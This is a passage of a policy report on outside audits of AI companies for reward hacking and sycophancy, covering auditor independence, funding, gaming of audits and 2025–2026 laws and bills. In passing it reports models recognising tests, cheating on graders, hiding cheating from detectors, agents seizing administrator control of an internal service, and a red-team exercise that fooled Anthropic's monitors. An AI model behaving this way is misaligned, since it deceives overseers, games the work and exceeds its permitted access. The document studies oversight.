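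Real materials help less when the scenario is strange. In an audit that gave a model the chance to prevent its own shutdown, rewriting the scenario in more detail fooled the judge 15.0% of the time, and adding real materials raised this only to 19.3%. The team also failed to make audits of ordinary chat more realistic. This is a problem for testing sycophancy, because flattery happens mostly in chat and an auditor may struggle to invent a user whose troubles seem real.

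Outside evaluators can sometimes make tests that are hard for models to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup from Britain's AI Security Institute whose sessions no tested model could reliably distinguish from real use. That result covers a limited set of scenarios, and the paper still lists models' awareness of tests as a limitation.

### Rules for independence

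The access in these proposals would let an auditor find problems, but the auditor must also be willing to report them. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they audit, and audit firms should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on any one client.

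Brundage and colleagues draw partly on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, to which METR contributed. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators also choose their own metrics and methods instead of confirming the company's. These terms would have helped with several problems in earlier AI evaluations. But Brundage and colleagues don't consider the payment rule sufficient, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business or continued access. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

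The limit on how much of its income an auditor can get from one client is hard to apply to AI. In other fields, it is typically 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. A specialist with four equally large AI clients would get 25% from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A giant consultancy would easily meet the usual limit, but it is also more likely to sell its client's products. So an AI company should not be able to claim that its auditor is independent just because the auditor has many other clients.

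### Who could do the job

Nonprofits, consultancies, government institutes and rival AI companies could all contribute to an audit, but their incentives and capabilities differ.

| Candidate | Incentives | Strengths | Usual source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist nonprofits, such as METR | No product to sell, but need companies' cooperation | Experience with cheating and internal records | Donors and grants |
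| Consultancies, such as Accenture | May earn money from customers of the audited model | Large staff and knowledge of business use | The audited company |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | No product, but governments may want AI investment | Technical staff and public standing | Taxpayers |
| Rival AI companies | Gain if a competitor looks bad, but may fear retaliation | Best knowledge of how to train large models | Their own revenue |

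Of the nonprofits, METR has the most relevant experience, and it has no product incentive. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for at most about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million or more each, but METR also plans to spend the money on research. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in their program.

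METR lists charitable foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses payment from frontier developers and donations from their employees, but accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. If a company withdrew this free use, METR could perhaps buy the computing time, but not access to internal records.

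Funding alone would not solve an auditor's hiring problem. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but an auditor cannot offer shares in the companies it audits. Those shares may be worth far more than the salary, especially when a company is preparing to go public. Even so, METR reported in June that it had hired excellent researchers, including some from leading PhD programs. It may be harder to find enough people to audit several companies at once, since METR already has six working at Anthropic.

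Consultancies can hire faster and know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures. They could verify that a model passed the required tests before launch, or that staff recorded their objections. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining large firms with specialists under a lead auditor responsible for the whole report. Consultancies are less suitable for that role if they also help sell the model. If METR found evidence of reward hacking while working under Accenture, Accenture would decide how prominently to report it.

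Government institutes don't depend on sales, and some have substantial expertise. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers shared guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. But a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a damaging report. Government institutes also don't always get full access. The AI Security Institute couldn't see all of the reasoning by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

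Rival AI companies understand the technology best. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Exchanges like this are a good way to find problems that one company has forgotten to test for. For example, Anthropic had a sycophancy test years before OpenAI did. But companies are unlikely to show a competitor their reward signals or A/B test results, and readers may suspect that the competitor wrote a harsh report as marketing or a gentle one as a favor.

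A specialist nonprofit therefore seems the best lead auditor for reward hacking, with a consultancy checking procedures and a government institute repeating some of the tests. The nonprofit would need more reliable funding than donations. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and recommends a common fund paid for by frontier AI companies.

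The proposal would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The forum could reasonably collect the money, but it should not choose the auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments mainly as a supplement to companies' own work, useful "where appropriate" for building confidence in their claims. MINT reports that Miles Brundage, whose auditing institute AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Gujarat's pollution audits now follow this rule.

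### Are outsiders competent enough?

AI companies can object that few outsiders know enough to audit them. OpenAI had outside experts review the methods of some worst-case experiments rather than run the experiments, because the work needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". Apollo Research agrees that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders can. It is even skeptical of having outside assessors help debug reward hacking that slows down training, since developers already have the skill and the incentive to fix it.

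An auditor's main tasks are to draw a fair sample, check how many hacks a detector misses, and compare the published account with the records. These tasks require technical knowledge, statistics and a willingness to ask awkward questions, but an auditor does not need to be better than the developer at training a model. Outsiders are most useful for finding hacks the company has less reason to look for, such as flattery that users enjoy and cheating that improves a benchmark score.

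Outsiders have also found problems at leading companies. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The exercise shows that an outsider can test a monitoring system thoroughly enough to find both its weaknesses and its strengths.

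The objection is stronger against requiring AAL-3 audits of every developer right away. There may not be enough qualified people, and poor audits could give customers false confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors, training academics to help, and having specialists take narrow roles under an experienced lead. They accept that recent employees of AI companies may have to serve in such roles, because a long waiting period for everyone would exclude too many experts.

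### Would companies game the audit?

An audit result is itself a proxy, so companies may learn to raise it without improving their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become an exercise in ticking boxes.

A company can game an audit by submitting versions of a model until one passes, much as Meta could benefit from testing 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a model must complete 1,000 test sessions without a hack, and its true hack rate is 1 in 500. It has about a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the company submits ten versions with this hack rate, the chance that at least one passes is 77%. With 3,000 sessions per version, that chance falls to about 2%. Auditors should therefore use large samples and publish the number of versions they tested.

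A company could also train its model on the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to do this, and an auditor can guard against it by keeping the questions secret. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure computing environment where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. According to MINT, these protections probably increased the computing needed by less than 5%, and the main burden was legal agreements and code review.

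In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google ran part of the system that verified the environment. The test used prompts about safety rather than long coding tasks in which a model might cheat, and neither party published a score. The method can keep test prompts from leaking, but it does not show why a model behaves as it does.

The criterion for passing matters just as much. If a company fails the audit whenever its model cheats in more than 1% of sessions, it has a reason to teach the model to hide its cheating. If it passes whenever its published rate matches the auditor's, then a company whose auditor finds 5% will pass if it reported 5% and fail if it reported 1%. Customers may still prefer a lower rate, so the company would keep some incentive to hide cheating from the detector. Auditors could make this harder by using detectors that the company has never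 seen and replacing them from time to time.

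## Laws and bills that would require outside audits

Outside evaluators have so far seen AI companies' internal records only when the companies agreed. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to change that, and a bill in Congress would go further. But most of these rules are about preventing catastrophes, and most reward hacking isn't catastrophic.

### Rules already passed

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

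Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers. At OpenAI's current rate of revenue, 3% would be about $1.5 billion.

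California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for managing catastrophic risks), report critical safety incidents and protect some whistleblowers. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois became the first state to require one when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), starting in 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with the law. OpenAI endorsed the bill (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

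California instead passed rules for auditors on September 9, without requiring AI developers in general to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organizations to charge the company they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. If someone later sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, which gives companies some reason to volunteer for one.

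Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom soon afterward ordered officials to make some deadlines about a year earlier, and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies.

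On September 10, Newsom also signed SB 1119, which covers children's use of companion chatbots. It does require audits, and it is the only one of these laws that mentions flattery.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would create two kinds of outside checks.

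The first is an annual compliance audit. It would apply to developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework.

The second is an ongoing assessment of whether that framework is good enough. It would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the organization would report to the official and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before the official saw it.

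| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | California SB 1119 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Signed; first audits due by 2029 | Bill | Bill |
| Who appoints the auditor | The company under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations | No audit required | The company | The company | The company |
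| Who pays | Usually the company; the Commission for its own evaluations | No audit required | The company | The company, but not according to results | The company, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
| Licensed? | No | No audit required | Must register from 2029 | No | Yes |
| What the auditor may see | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | No audit required | Documents reasonably necessary for the audit | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, unredacted |
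| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed | The company's framework and its reports on new models | A high-level summary | A summary and a redacted report | The same, but officials can review the redactions |
| Penalty for withholding | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
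| Protection for staff who speak up | Yes, for reporting breaches of the Act | Yes, for some safety staff | Only under California's general law | None added | None added |

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose their own auditors, which Gujarat stopped its factories from doing. But the bill has rough equivalents of two other safeguards. The Commerce official could order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. The official would also have to revoke the license of an auditor that approved inadequately protected models, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This resembles the payment rule Bova recommends, in which an auditor loses its fee for missing unsafe behavior.

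The threat of losing a license would matter a great deal because the bill shields these organizations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. DeFond and colleagues gave fear of lawsuits as one reason financial auditors are honest.

The bill has not reached the House floor. Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

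Anthropic has also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a license under Anthropic's bill, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model, and the company could then challenge the order. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company has promised to rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough.

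In November, Amodei went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### Would a company have to report cheating?

These audits would not cover most reward hacking. Both checks in the FRONTIER Act concern catastrophic risk, and a coding agent that copies the grader's answers falls far below the threshold for that. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California and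 Illinois use almost the same definition.

The compliance audit could still uncover cheating if the company's framework included a promise to measure it, but this gives a company a reason to leave the promise out. The Commerce official, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks, could prevent that by requiring a test for reward hacking.

The ongoing assessment is more promising because a verification organization would have to decide whether it could trust the company's safety tests. A model that cheats on coding tests might also cheat on safety tests, so a competent assessor would want to know how often it cheats. But the published report would need to mention cheating only if it affected the assessment of catastrophic risk.

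Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include losing control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

This rule might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI learned on July 5 that its agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If it had recognized this as a loss of control, its report would have been due on July 8, three days before the main attack began. An official could then have asked why OpenAI had resumed testing on July 7. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI might have concluded that it had nothing to report. The report would also have gone to the government confidentially, so the public would not have seen it.

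The bill's ban on misleading statements is also narrow. It would bar developers from knowingly creating a false impression in the report they publish with a new model, but only about subjects the bill requires the report to cover. Those subjects don't include how often the model cheats, so a company could still publish whichever cheating rate looked best.

The bill also leaves out models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, which can cheat and flatter too. The Commerce official could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Mondaq's article on the Illinois law reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026.

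The European rules come closer to requiring a report. The Act's main threshold is a tenth as high, at 10²⁵ operations, and the code requires companies to always assess four risks, including loss of control. A company would have trouble assessing that risk properly without considering how its model gets around graders and monitors. But most of the detail would go to the Commission.

### Flattery, children and consumer law

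Catastrophic-risk laws are an even worse fit for sycophancy. Even if ChatGPT caused all of the nearly 50 mental health crises that the Times found, none would have met the threshold, because they were separate incidents. Europe's code also covers harmful manipulation, but mainly the strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that tells lonely people what they want to hear.

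From July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with anyone under 18, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also try to prevent the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it emotionally, discouraging them from taking breaks, or suggesting that they need to come back often. California defines companion chatbots broadly enough that ChatGPT plausibly counts as one.

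Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes SB 1119 as the first American law to require independent child safety audits. Existing chatbots must have their first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Companies must also get an audit before releasing a substantial update if their own assessment shows that it increases the risk to children. The auditor would examine the company's controls against flattery and could ask how it knows that they work. A company would have trouble answering if it had never tested for flattery, which OpenAI had not done before its April 2025 update.

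The penalties could be large because they apply per affected child. If a company negligently exposed 100,000 children in California to an update that made its AI flatter users, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. By comparison, a penalty of $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would cost OpenAI less than 1% of its revenue.

Under SB 1119, the public might not learn how often a chatbot flatters children. The company would publish only a high-level summary of the audit. It would send a somewhat fuller summary to the attorney general, who could request the report itself if there were cause, and the report would remain confidential after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million would not need an audit until 2032. The bill would protect adults only if a company chose to treat all its users as children instead of determining their ages.

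For adults, the best existing tool may be consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised a low rate of cheating that it knew to be misleading, the FTC could treat the claim as false advertising. Not disclosing the rate would be harder to punish, because the FTC would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them.

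The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The inquiry covers the connection between engagement and harm, which the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic have not been asked to study. But the FTC does not have to publish the answers, and it must protect trade secrets. The FTC has also opened a wider investigation of the industry since the Hugging Face attack.

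States can also use consumer law against misleading claims, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. The FRONTIER Act would leave general consumer laws and laws protecting children in place, but it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws the bill would override. A state could probably still require companies to publish sycophancy rates, because sycophancy is not a catastrophic risk under the bill.

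### Regulatory capture and cost

Some critics think these plans would mainly help the companies that support them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law and its lobbyists' support for parts of the FRONTIER Act could raise the same suspicion. But large companies may support a rule because it is reasonable, or because they expect a stricter one without it. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits.

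Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that if only three firms qualify as assessors and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage could keep competitors out just as a ban would. This concern is serious because only a few dozen evaluation organizations exist. In anticipation of a shortage, the bill would require the government to study the market for assessors every year, but the study would not itself increase the number of assessors.

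The cost to small companies is less of a problem, because the thresholds exclude them. A developer that just qualifies for the compliance audit has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If each annual audit cost $1 million, three audits would add 0.3% to that spending. But if the developer had earned only $50 million in those three years, the audits would equal 6% of its revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could notice the cost.

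According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle, but agrees that it is notoriously difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. The objection is correct about cheating rates, which vary widely depending on how cheating is defined. It is weaker against a simpler audit that checks whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run and whether its published results match its records.

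### Complaints that the plans are too weak

Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without licenses for evaluators, the government would have less power to exclude lenient ones, and companies would have more freedom to choose them. Anthropic might answer that licensing could worsen the shortage of evaluators. But its bill would also make it hard for the government to act on troubling audit findings, since officials would have to win in court first.

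Some critics of the FRONTIER Act want a stronger government role. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough. Government review would stop companies from choosing their own reviewer, but officials would still need enough technical staff and the independence to publish embarrassing results.

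Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. These records matter especially for reward hacking, because an auditor who arrives a year later will need notes on how staff responded when a model cheated during training.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers without auditors

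Lawmakers could also require disclosure without creating an auditing industry. For example, they could make companies report which tests from a standard list they ran on each major update, and what they found. This would cost little and would apply equally to competing companies.

The weakness of a disclosure law is that nobody would routinely check companies' answers. Under Europe's Digital Services Act, Meta and TikTok listed safety tools without saying how well they worked. A disclosure law would have to specify which figures companies must report, and some companies might still choose easy test cases.

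Whistleblowers could catch some false reports. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to silence employees, but it covers only those who work on critical safety incidents, and it mainly protects reports about catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself. A member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team would probably not have been protected for reporting that a ChatGPT update was too flattering.

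California's general whistleblower law is more useful here because it protects employees who report violations of any law. Once SB 1119's rules apply in July 2027, the whistleblower law could protect an employee who tells the state that a company is doing nothing to stop its chatbot from excessively flattering children. It might not protect an employee who reports the same behavior toward adults, unless the company had also misled its customers.

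Federal protection against retaliation is less certain. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, included a section against retaliation. The July bill has no such section, although it would arguably leave California's protections in place. CalMatters reports that AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees, which matters if an audit firm wants to keep a client happy.

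Whistleblowers can't reveal a result that nobody measured, and few people will risk their careers to report that a chatbot seems slightly too agreeable. But they can tell an auditor where to look, for instance by mentioning a Slack channel like the one about HH.
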